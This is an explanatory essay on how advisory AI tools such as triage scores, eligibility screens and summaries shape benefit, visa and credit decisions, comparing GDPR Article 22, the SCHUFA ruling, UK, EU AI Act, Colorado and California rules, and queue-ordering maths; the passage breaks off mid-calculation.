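# Keeping AI out of gatekeeping decisions while letting it advise

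## What counts as gatekeeping and what counts as advice

A gatekeeping decision determines whether a person gets a benefit, permission, service or treatment. Caseworkers who grant or refuse disability pensions make these decisions, as do visa officers and insurers' doctors who approve operations. Many of them now use software that goes through the file first and produces a summary, score, warning flag or recommended answer. These are all advisory output, meaning anything a system gives a human decision-maker to use.

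A common rule lets such software advise but reserves the decision, or at least the refusal, for a person. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but says it "may not reject anyone on its own". The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs one of the country's largest disability benefit programmes, describes a similar practice. "There is no artificial intelligence in our systems that makes a denial decision," Margarita Devlin, a senior official in its benefits branch, told Congress in April 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk. A good deal happens to a claim before it reaches the person who decides, and how much such a rule protects the claimant depends on those earlier steps.

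### One claim from form to appeal

Frank Doyle is an invented claimant, a 58-year-old roofer who hurt his back in a fall and has applied for a disability benefit. His case goes through roughly the stages that the VA lists for its own disability claims, plus an appeal.

At intake, Doyle fills in a form and attaches scans of his doctor's letters. Software can read the scans, pull out the names, dates and diagnoses, and file each document by type. According to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of Congress's audit office, VA expects generative AI to take over intake, classification and even "preliminary adjudication". Doyle notices only an acknowledgment on his screen. If the software reads the year of his fall as 2012 when he wrote 2021, he will not notice, and the mistake may stay in the claim to the end.

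Next the agency has to work out who should handle each claim and in what order. Software can give Doyle's claim a triage score, a number or category that sorts cases by urgency, risk or complexity before anyone decides them. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used a predictive model for this nationally since February 2008. According to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, the model picks out new applications where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to get, and staff can approve some of these in days instead of months. Software can also run an eligibility screen, a check that marks a claim as apparently qualifying, not qualifying or needing investigation. Doyle doesn't see the score or the mark, only the weeks going by or an unexpected letter asking about his savings.

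In July 2026, 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were at the evidence stage, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Some software helps at this stage by simply retrieving records. SSA can now obtain complete medical records "within seconds or minutes", an official told Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*. Other tools check the evidence against the rules. VA's Automated Decision Support, described in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026), can check whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, and then shows the claims processor a screen that marks the requirement as satisfied. Another VA official told the same hearing that the processor can look for anything the tool has missed. Doyle's caseworker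 can do the same if she has the time and some reason to suspect a gap. Doyle himself notices only the requests for a letter from his old employer and for a visit to an examining doctor.

A person then decides the claim. In real VA claims, one official assembles the file and another rules on it, according to the Maine Bureau of Veterans' Services. Doyle's caseworker opens the file and finds a two-page summary that recommends refusing the benefit because he seems to have done light work since the fall. She is the reviewer, the person who must consider the system's output before a decision takes effect. If she reads further, she may learn that the light work was two unpaid afternoons in his brother's shop, and grant the benefit. That would be an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

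Overriding a recommendation can mean extra work for the reviewer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a benefits tool that a public register of algorithms describes as decision support, with caseworkers having the final say. One participant in the research pointed out that the register entry cannot show caseworkers' working conditions. They said a caseworker who is short of time may have to write a report explaining why they departed from Avola's recommendation, and quality-assurance staff then check that report. Suppose Doyle's caseworker has forty files to close that day, so she follows the recommendation and sends Doyle a refusal letter in her own name.

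Doyle appeals, and software can work at this stage too. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that Nevada planned for contested unemployment claims. It would read the hearing transcript and the documents and recommend a ruling, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the ruling if they agreed with it, or revise the text if they disagreed, in which case the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Doyle would see a person listen to him at the hearing and would later receive a signed ruling, but he could not tell from it who or what had composed the reasons.

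Under the definitions above, Doyle's case contains just two gatekeeping decisions, one made by the caseworker and the other by the referee, both human. The software only gave advice and did clerical work.

### Wrong flags

A false positive is a case that a screen wrongly picks out, and a false negative is one that it wrongly misses. Which error hurts the claimant depends on what the screen is meant to find. If it is meant to find doubtful claims, a false positive puts an eligible claimant under investigation, and a false negative lets through someone who does not qualify. SSA's model is meant to find strong claims, so a false positive moves a weak claim to the front of the queue, and a false negative leaves a strong claim waiting for months with the rest.

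A reviewer should be wary of flags even from a fairly good screen. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 claimants, 100 do not qualify. The screen flags 150 people, 70 of them correctly, so it misses 30 who do not qualify and wrongly flags 80 who do. Those 80 are fewer than one in ten of the 900 eligible claimants, but more than half of the people whom caseworkers now treat as suspect.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) retells a real case that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil made known. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The result was wrong, and the error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

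### Why people want a person at the gate

People want somebody who can catch such errors and somebody to answer for them. The Veterans of Foreign Wars wants a qualified employee to review all AI-assisted work before a decision goes out. Its statement *PACT Act Implementation* argues that claims depend on nuanced medical evidence and personal circumstances that automated systems cannot fully evaluate alone. Claimants also want a hearing. Doyle wants to tell someone about his brother's shop, and he wants that person to have the power to act on it. American administrative law has an old maxim to this effect, "the one who hears must be the one who decides", which comes from *Morgan v. United States* and is recalled in a review in the online law journal *Jotwell*.

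*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists further roles for a human in an automated process, including justifying the outcome, protecting dignity and supplying friction (slowing the process down). These roles require different working conditions. Someone who is there to catch mistakes needs the case file, time to review it and the power to reject the result, none of which a person needs just to take the blame. A rule that requires only "a human" leaves open which role that person will fill for the claimant.

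Another worry is scale, because a faulty rule in software spoils every case it touches, not just one caseworker's. *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), examined software that grants death benefits to survivors with no person involved. It found that of about 8,100 such grants in one year, at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. Most decisions, for instance, listed the death certificate as the only evidence. An analyst had reported this fault in April 2020, but the office in charge closed the report within the month and changed nothing. Inspectors still found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. The evidence did support most of the grants, and the inspectors estimated that at least 2% had wrong payments, so the example shows how far a fault spreads more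 than how much harm it does. VA has since revised the checklist for inspecting automated decisions, and VA OIG closed the related recommendation in July 2026.

### Why they want the advice, and what human gatekeepers cost

Agencies mostly turn to software because they have more cases than their staff can handle. Thomas recalls that VA had to adjudicate 260,000 new and previously denied claims after it accepted in 2010 that certain diseases were linked to Agent Orange. In the Canadian government's register of 409 AI systems, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences*, departments repeatedly gave "reducing workload" and "managing backlogs" as reasons for using them. Agencies also want consistency, since a fixed rule treats Doyle and his neighbour alike regardless of when their cases are decided.

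It is harder to say how much the advice has helped. VA reports that its average processing time fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in spring 2026, and Devlin said automation was central to the drop. According to MeriTalk, Representative Mark Takano replied that VA had forecast in 2022 that claims would surge and then decline. Accuracy is also in dispute. VA cites a rate of 94%, which counts each issue within a claim separately. At the hearing that Government Executive covered, a congressman pointed out that the rate is 83% when whole claims are counted. The two figures are compatible, since a claim with three issues would be entirely correct about 83% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94) if errors fell at random. Neither figure separates the software's contribution from the staff's.

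Human gatekeepers also have a poor record with the unfavourable decisions that the usual rule reserves for them. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that claims processors made at least one error in about 9,300 of the 27,100 cases (34%) in which they proposed or made cuts to veterans' payments.

Huq takes the argument furthest. He examines the grounds for claiming a right to a human decision and finds that none of them supports a general right. He argues that American courts judge accuracy by whether a process keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, and that machine learning often produces fewer false positives and false negatives than people do when both can perform the task. Human decisions may not offer more intelligible reasons either, since a defendant confused by the criminal courts may understand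 them no better than he would an algorithm. Even dignity may favour the machine, because a claimant in a mass system often meets an official who ranks him in minutes and may dislike him. Huq proposes instead a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, agrees and adds that some people now wait years for a human ruling, and that many of them might well prefer an automated one.

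In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply that arguments from human failings understate what deciding about people involves, including its emotional and moral side. The accuracy argument is also weaker for benefits than for bail. Huq's examples of superior accuracy come from bail and domestic-violence cases, where later events show whether the prediction was right. No later event will show in the same way whether Doyle was too disabled to work, because that is partly a judgment about what one can ask of a man with his injury. This difference does not weaken the argument from delay.

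### Who signs and who determines

Both camps tend to treat a case as a single decision made by either a person or a machine. Huq himself notes that humans nearly always take part somewhere, so the dispute is really about when they do. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines this issue in European data protection law. It argues that automation early in a process can foreclose later outcomes even when a human makes the final decision, and that attention to the last step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article in *Jotwell*, calls this perhaps the most significant problem it raises, because the early steps set the choices that the final decision-maker faces.

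VA officials say that no AI in their systems denies a claim. VA employees say that an automated review tool's mistakes can delay or deny benefits, according to Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*. Both statements can be true, because the officials are talking about who signs the decision and the employees about what determines the outcome. If two claims match in every fact except the software's output, and the claimants fare differently, then the output made the difference, whoever signed the letters. A rule about who signs may leave that difference unchanged. We still need to find out whether this happens in practice, and how often.

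Advice can determine an outcome in three ways. The first is by setting the order in which cases are handled. If a low triage score leaves Doyle waiting eleven months, he may lose his house or give up his claim, even though the score itself doesn't deny the claim. Where money or places run out, the people at the back of the queue get none. SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project* describes how the agency, concerned that its fast track might be unfair, hired a research firm to look for bias by race, ethnicity, sex and age.

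A second route is scrutiny. A claim with a high risk score goes to an officer who asks for more documents and checks them more closely, which produces more grounds for refusal. Doyle's muddled dates would have gone unnoticed if nobody had marked the file as risky. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an official can stay responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence.

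The remaining route is screening, where a mark such as "apparently does not qualify" gives the reviewer a provisional answer before she opens the file. Das and colleagues argue that tools which recommend actions or route cases can narrow an official's room for judgment even though the official formally keeps the authority to decide, particularly when the recommendations match performance targets. They studied register entries rather than officials at work, so for Canada this remains a well-founded suspicion. A screen can also decide which files the reviewer sees at all. If Doyle's caseworker gets only the claims marked doubtful, she can clear an eligible claimant whom the screen flagged by mistake, but she can't catch the ineligible claimants it let through because she never sees their files.

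## How laws separate a decision from advice

Laws that limit automated decisions define them in two main ways. EU and British data protection law and California's privacy rules mostly stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado statute apply when the software's output influences the result, even if people review the file afterwards. (Some other rules, such as US state laws on insurance denials, allow only a person to issue a denial.) The choice of definition matters to Frank Doyle because a caseworker signed his refusal, but software had already put his claim in a queue, marked it and written the summary she relied on.

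### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

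The word "solely" seems to exclude most advisory systems from Article 22. Doyle's caseworker opened the file, read something and signed, so on a plain reading the article does not cover his refusal. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 narrow this exclusion a little. A token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But this is still a test of the person at the end of the process.

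*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German credit case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, turned attention to the score itself. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after the credit agency whose scores were at issue. SCHUFA gives its clients a score for each consumer, such as the probability that the person will repay a loan. It calculates the score by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics.

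A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. A benefits agency makes roughly the same claim when it says that its software only advises. The state data protection commissioner declined to act. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

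The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. On the third condition, the effect on OQ, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that too low a score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases".

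The court supported this reading by pointing to a gap in protection that would otherwise arise. A person can demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but only from whoever made it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have that information but owe OQ nothing, because it had only done preparatory work. The bank might owe her an explanation but be unable to give one, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that, after the ruling, the credit agency has the duty to comply.

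The SCHUFA judgment did not outlaw credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether a German exemption permits it. The judgment also leaves many questions unresolved for anyone who runs an advisory system.

The biggest uncertainty is how much a bank must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score is a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether a score would still be a decision if lenders refused 60% of low scorers. An applicant cannot collect such figures, and the organisation that could has little reason to.

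It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond cases with three parties. The court based its argument about the gap on the relationship between a scored person, a scoring company and a lender. A benefits agency that builds its own model and employs its own caseworkers has all the information in one place, so that gap does not arise. The broad reading of "decision" could still apply to the agency, but the court did not have to rule on that.

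Article 22 is also harder to apply to queues. The banks used SCHUFA's score to decide whether to lend, but an agency that sorts claims by a triage score relies on it completely for the order and perhaps not at all for the result. Whether Article 22 covers the sorting then depends on whether a long wait affects the claimant about as seriously as a legal decision would. There is a good case that it does for someone like Doyle, who may lose his house while he waits.

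In a later judgment, from February 2025, the court ruled on what a claimant can demand when Article 22 does apply. The case concerned an Austrian mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), published by Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, reports that the phone company refused the contract because the customer failed an automated credit check, although her score was good. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

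The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of digital reforms, and the part on AI became law in July 2026. A separate proposal in the package would rewrite Article 22 as a list of permitted cases and let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so adopting it would not settle the questions that SCHUFA left open.

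### "No meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive scheme built on safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026). Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

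Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define exactly what makes involvement meaningful, but it is usually understood as review by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, so heavy reliance on a score counts against a claim that a human was involved. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case.

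The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the relaxation leaves stricter rules in place for special category data, which includes health information. Disability claims contain a lot of health information, so a British agency handling Doyle's claim would benefit little from the looser rules.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In *What is ADM?* (2026), a chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO says an organisation must ask whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants organisations to answer all three questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point.

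In one of the ICO's examples, a hospital's software uses incoming patients' symptoms, medical history and demographic details to sort them into urgency categories and triage them. The ICO classes the risk prediction as profiling, and using it to triage patients without meaningful human involvement as automated decision-making. The order of treatment is significant enough to count as a decision, even though no one is refused treatment and a doctor presumably sees every patient eventually. The doctor's later involvement does not make up for the lack of human involvement in the triage.

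This goes further than SCHUFA, where the score led to an actual refusal. Neither the guidance nor SCHUFA, which was decided after Brexit, binds British courts, though they may take SCHUFA into account. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026), and in mid-June the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presented the guidance as a draft.

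### The AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act starts from the purpose a provider intends for a system. Its Annex III lists uses that make a system "high-risk". High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight, among other things. For most of the listed uses, the Act also entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It does not generally require a person to make the decision.

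According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether the system falls within Annex III of the AI Act. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to look at the output. An agency's claim that its software only advises does not settle whether the software is high-risk.

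Annex III covers systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and systems used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission counts a system that only evaluates eligibility as high-risk, even if it never grants or refuses anything. Its examples cover all three ways advice can determine an outcome. A system that prioritises claims for unemployment support is high-risk because it influences when, and in effect whether, people get the money. A system that flags claims for fraud is high-risk even though a human case handler takes over immediately, because the flag exposes the claimant to further scrutiny, delay or refusal. A system that makes recommendations on eligibility is also high-risk. A tool that only identifies the office or official responsible for a claim is not high-risk.

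In migration, the Act covers risk assessments of people who want to enter or stay in a country, along with systems that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. A program that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying is high-risk. Checking that an application is complete is usually exempt, and so is sorting files by public and objective criteria, as long as the sorting does not determine which procedure the applicant goes through.

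The entry on emergencies covers software used to classify emergency calls, dispatch responders or triage emergency patients. Here too, the European Commission includes software that leaves the decision to a person, such as a tool that listens to waiting calls and alerts the call-taker when one seems life-threatening. Triage software that qualifies as a medical device may become high-risk by a separate route. The entry does not cover software that schedules ordinary medical appointments.

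#### Preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, on the theory that they do not materially influence decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or only prepare for an assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, although the European Commission wants them to read the conditions narrowly.

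Providers of most advisory tools would like to use the fourth of these exemptions. The draft guidelines draw the line between general information and output about the case in hand. Software that shows a caseworker the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, while software that evaluates the claim or recommends a result is not. A chatbot can tell a caseworker the claimant's age and remain exempt, but it is high-risk if it answers legal questions about that claimant's eligibility.

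The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker, partly because she must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But if the software left a specialist's finding out of Doyle's summary, a caseworker with forty files to close that day might never find out, and he could lose the benefit as surely as if the software had recommended refusal. The guidelines allow human involvement to serve as evidence that a task is only preparatory, so the exemption is consistent with them. However, it assumes that caseworkers read the original reports, and agencies usually buy a summariser so that caseworkers won't have to. Doyle's actual summary would fall outside the exemption anyway, because it recommended refusal.

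The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers evaluating aspects of a person such as health, economic situation, reliability and behaviour. Simply sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, and scoring the risk of a shipping container is not profiling either. Scoring how likely a claimant is to qualify or to commit fraud almost certainly is. This may be the most useful provision in the Act for someone in Doyle's position, because it denies the exemption to most triage scores without anyone having to prove how much those scores influence officials.

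Providers cannot avoid the limit by splitting a system into harmless parts. The draft guidelines give the example of a program that calculates overstay rates for whole groups and a simple set of rules that applies those rates to named travellers. Neither would be high-risk under that entry alone, but together they are, because they flag individuals for extra checks.

None of this applies yet. The law that amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, reports that the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027. The consultation on the guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, and in early September the European Commission's public summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026),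 still described them as drafts.

### Colorado and California

Colorado and California show how much a law's coverage can depend on a verb. Colorado's first AI Act, passed in 2024, covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The Act drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it over the summer while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

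For the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) to apply, software must "materially influence" a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The old test was met if the output could have changed the result, so the new one is, on its face, harder to meet. But the statute counts ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome, along with anything else that meaningfully alters "how a consequential decision is made". A court could read that to cover a change in the process even if the result stayed the same. The attorney general may issue rules to clarify the phrase, including presumptions and objective indicators.

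The statute's exclusions matter as much as its test. It excludes administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management as long as they do not materially influence access to a service. The exclusion for fraud-prevention technology has no such condition, so the law may not cover a flag that sends an honest claimant to investigators. The European Commission gives almost the same flag as an example of a high-risk system. The statute also exempts most health-care bodies covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, except for their employment decisions.

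Human review does not exempt a system from Colorado's law. An organisation that uses a covered system must give notice, and after an unfavourable decision it has thirty days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can then request correction of inaccurate data and "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output, so a caseworker who read only Doyle's two-page summary would not meet the definition.

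The new statute grants these rights but drops the old Act's duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, its mandatory risk-management programmes and its annual impact assessments, as Holland & Knight (2026) note. Only the attorney general can enforce it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The statute lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but it puts its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include public agencies such as welfare offices.

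California's privacy regulator finished its rules in September 2025, and businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and they define the second phrase as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recommendation that is nearly always followed can therefore fall outside the rules if the person deciding meets those conditions.

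An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, for example by producing a score that serves as a key factor. The regulator removed that wording, so the rules don't cover a lender whose staff give a credit score great weight but examine each application. In Colorado, the same score would probably count as a material influence. The Californian rules don't cover Doyle's claim anyway, because they apply to businesses and their list of significant decisions leaves out public benefits.

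### Decisions made in stages

Two years before SCHUFA, Binns and Veale described five complications in applying Article 22 to decisions made in several stages. Most of them also arise under the newer laws.

Human review may reach only some people. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims. Its software grants 500, refuses 200 and passes the 300 doubtful ones to well-trained caseworkers. The agency can truthfully say that its process includes careful human review, but nobody reviewed the other 700 claims, including the 200 that were refused. Article 22 gives its right to each individual, which suggests judging each case separately. Doyle's legal position would then depend on which group the software put him in, and he has no way of knowing which it was. The software sorted all 1,000 claims automatically, including the 300 that later went to a caseworker.

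The harder problem is locating the decision. Doyle's claim has at least four candidates: the triage score, the mark from the eligibility screen, the recommendation in the summary and the caseworker's signature. The choice determines whether a human made the decision, since a human provides the signature but not the triage score. SCHUFA shows that a court can choose an earlier stage than the signature, and the ICO's warning about misidentifying the decision concerns the same problem. But there has to be a limit to how early a stage can count. Software that reads the date on a scanned form also produces an output that can affect the result, and few people would call that a decision.

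The seriousness of the effect is also ambiguous, so it may not supply a clear stopping point. Binns and Veale ask whether "significant" refers to effects that a system could have or only to those it does have. Imagine a fraud model that scores 1,000 claimants and sends 50 of them to investigators. The other 950 notice nothing. If possible effects count, the model made a significant decision about all 1,000. But if only actual effects count, the agency cannot tell whom Article 22 protects until it has run the model, and it should have had a legal basis before doing that. SCHUFA does not resolve this, because OQ had been refused a loan and so had suffered an actual effect.

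Early automation can rule out outcomes before an official decides, and focusing on the final decision can draw attention away from this. If software shortlists 50 of 500 applicants for supported housing, the official may choose freely and well among the 50 but can do nothing for the other 450. The agency may train its reviewers and lengthen their appointments while nobody examines the shortlist. The AI Act deals with this better than Article 22 because it classifies the shortlisting software by its purpose, largely regardless of what the official does next.

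Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. So far they look right. The CJEU did determine which step counted as the decision in SCHUFA, but it relied partly on a finding about how German banks behave, and the next court will need a similar finding for its own case.

### One ranking system under each test

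Suppose Doyle's agency builds its own model. The model uses each new disability claim, including the medical records and work history, to predict how likely the claim is to qualify. The agency handles claims from the highest score to the lowest, and those at the bottom wait about eleven months. Nobody checks the order. A trained caseworker, who does not see the score, then decides each claim on the full file. The table treats the agency as if it were in each jurisdiction in turn.

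| Test | What brings a system within it | Result for the ranking system | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as read in SCHUFA | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | The grant or refusal is outside, because a caseworker makes it. The ranking is arguably inside if an eleven-month wait is significant enough. | If caseworkers saw the score and refused nearly all low scorers, the score itself would probably be a decision. |
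| UK Article 22A | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | The ranking is probably inside, by analogy with the ICO's hospital example. The stricter rules apply because the model uses health data. | A person with the power and time to reorder the queue could take it outside. |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | An intended use on the list, whoever makes the final decision | High-risk from 2 December 2027, because it prioritises claims for an essential benefit. | A tool that only chose the responsible office would be outside. |
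| EU AI Act, exemption for preparatory tasks | A preparatory task, with no profiling | Not available, because the model profiles claimants. | Listing claims by date of receipt would involve no profiling. |
| Colorado, 2024 Act: "substantial factor" | Output that assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome | Doubtful, because the order does not help the caseworker decide. | Showing her the score would probably bring it inside. |
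| Colorado, 2026 statute: "materially influence" | Output that is a more than minimal factor and affects the outcome | Doubtful. The statute mentions ranking, but the agency could call this workflow management, and may not be "doing business". | The case for covering it would be stronger if the money ran out before the end of the queue. |
| California: "replace or substantially replace" | A business using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement | Outside, because this is a public agency deciding on public benefits and a caseworker examines each file. | A private lender that let the score refuse applicants by itself would be inside. |

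## How the order of a queue decides who is served

The harm from a low place in a queue depends on whether everyone in it is eventually served. If an agency has a fixed number of flats or shelter beds to give out, people far enough down the list get nothing. If it eventually serves everyone, as a visa office or an emergency department does, they wait longer than others. Frank Doyle's eleven months were a wait of this second kind.

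### Fixed places

Suppose a city has 40 supported flats and 200 applicants. Software sorts the applicants by need into a top tier of 30 people, a middle tier of 50 and a bottom tier of 120. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of sharing out places like these.

Under strict ranking, the city serves each tier in full before it turns to the next, and everyone in the tier where the flats run out has an equal chance. Let B be the number of places, A the number of people in higher tiers and n the number in the applicant's own tier. The applicant's chance of a place is then:

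- 1 if A + n is no more than B
- (B − A) / n if the places run out partway through the tier
- 0 if A is equal to B or larger

Under weighted shares, each tier gets a fixed fraction w of the places, and the chance of being served is wB / n, capped at 1. The table uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and adds a plain lottery for comparison.

| Tier | People | Strict ranking | Weighted shares | Lottery |
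|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 50 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Bottom | 120 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Under strict ranking, reading a bottom-tier file carefully makes no difference unless the caseworker can also change its tier. Weighted shares give the bottom tier a small chance of being served, but leave ten of the 30 neediest people unserved.

The two rules also give different results when people change tier. Suppose assessors move five people from the bottom tier to the top. Under strict ranking, the top tier takes 35 flats, and each middle-tier person's chance halves to 0.1, although nothing about them has changed. Under weighted shares, the middle tier keeps its 12 flats and 0.24 chance, while the top tier's chance drops to 0.57.

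Moon and Guha focus mainly on what happens to groups spread unevenly across the tiers. Suppose 100 applicants come from the north of the city, with 20 in the top tier, 30 in the middle and 50 at the bottom. The other 100 come from the south, with 10, 20 and 70. With 80 flats, strict ranking houses 50 northerners and 30 southerners. With 40 flats it houses, on average, 26 and 14, and with 15 flats, 10 and 5. As flats become scarcer, the gap shrinks from 20 people to 5, but a northerner's chance of getting one rises from 1.7 times to twice a southerner's. The ratio stays at 2 below 30 flats, because only the top tier is housed. Under the weighted shares, the ratio is about 1.5 for any number of flats up to 60.

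Moon and Guha argue that officials tend to look at the difference between two groups' chances, while applicants look at the ratio. They illustrate this with Toronto shelter figures and an assumed rule that families come before single adults. If only 5% of people in shelters get housing, strict ranking houses 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else, because refugees are more often in families. The difference is about one percentage point, but refugees have a 26% better chance. Replacing strict ranking with weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults cuts this advantage to 13%. They also warn of "explosive" disparities under scarcity, but this is right only where one group has hardly anyone in the top tier. In the Toronto example, the ratio is highest when housing is scarcest, but it isn't enormous.

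### Waiting

Now take an office that can handle 10 cases a week and receives 9. It might seem that no queue should form, but cases arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for this situation. It assumes a single caseworker, cases that arrive at random, handling times that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long) and no interruption of a case once she has started it. If λ cases arrive each week and the office can handle μ, the caseworker is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of her time, here 0.9. When she takes cases in order of arrival, the average wait before she opens a file is:

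ρ / (μ − λ) = 0.9 / (10 − 9) = 0.9 weeks

Suppose software now marks half the cases as priority, and she always takes a priority case next if there is one. Let ρ₁ be the fraction of her time that priority cases take up, here 0.45. The average waits become:

Priority cases: (ρ / μ) / (1 − ρ₁) = 0.09 / 0.55 ≈ 0.16 weeks

Ordinary cases: priority wait / (1 − ρ) ≈ 0.164 / 0.1 ≈ 1.64 weeks

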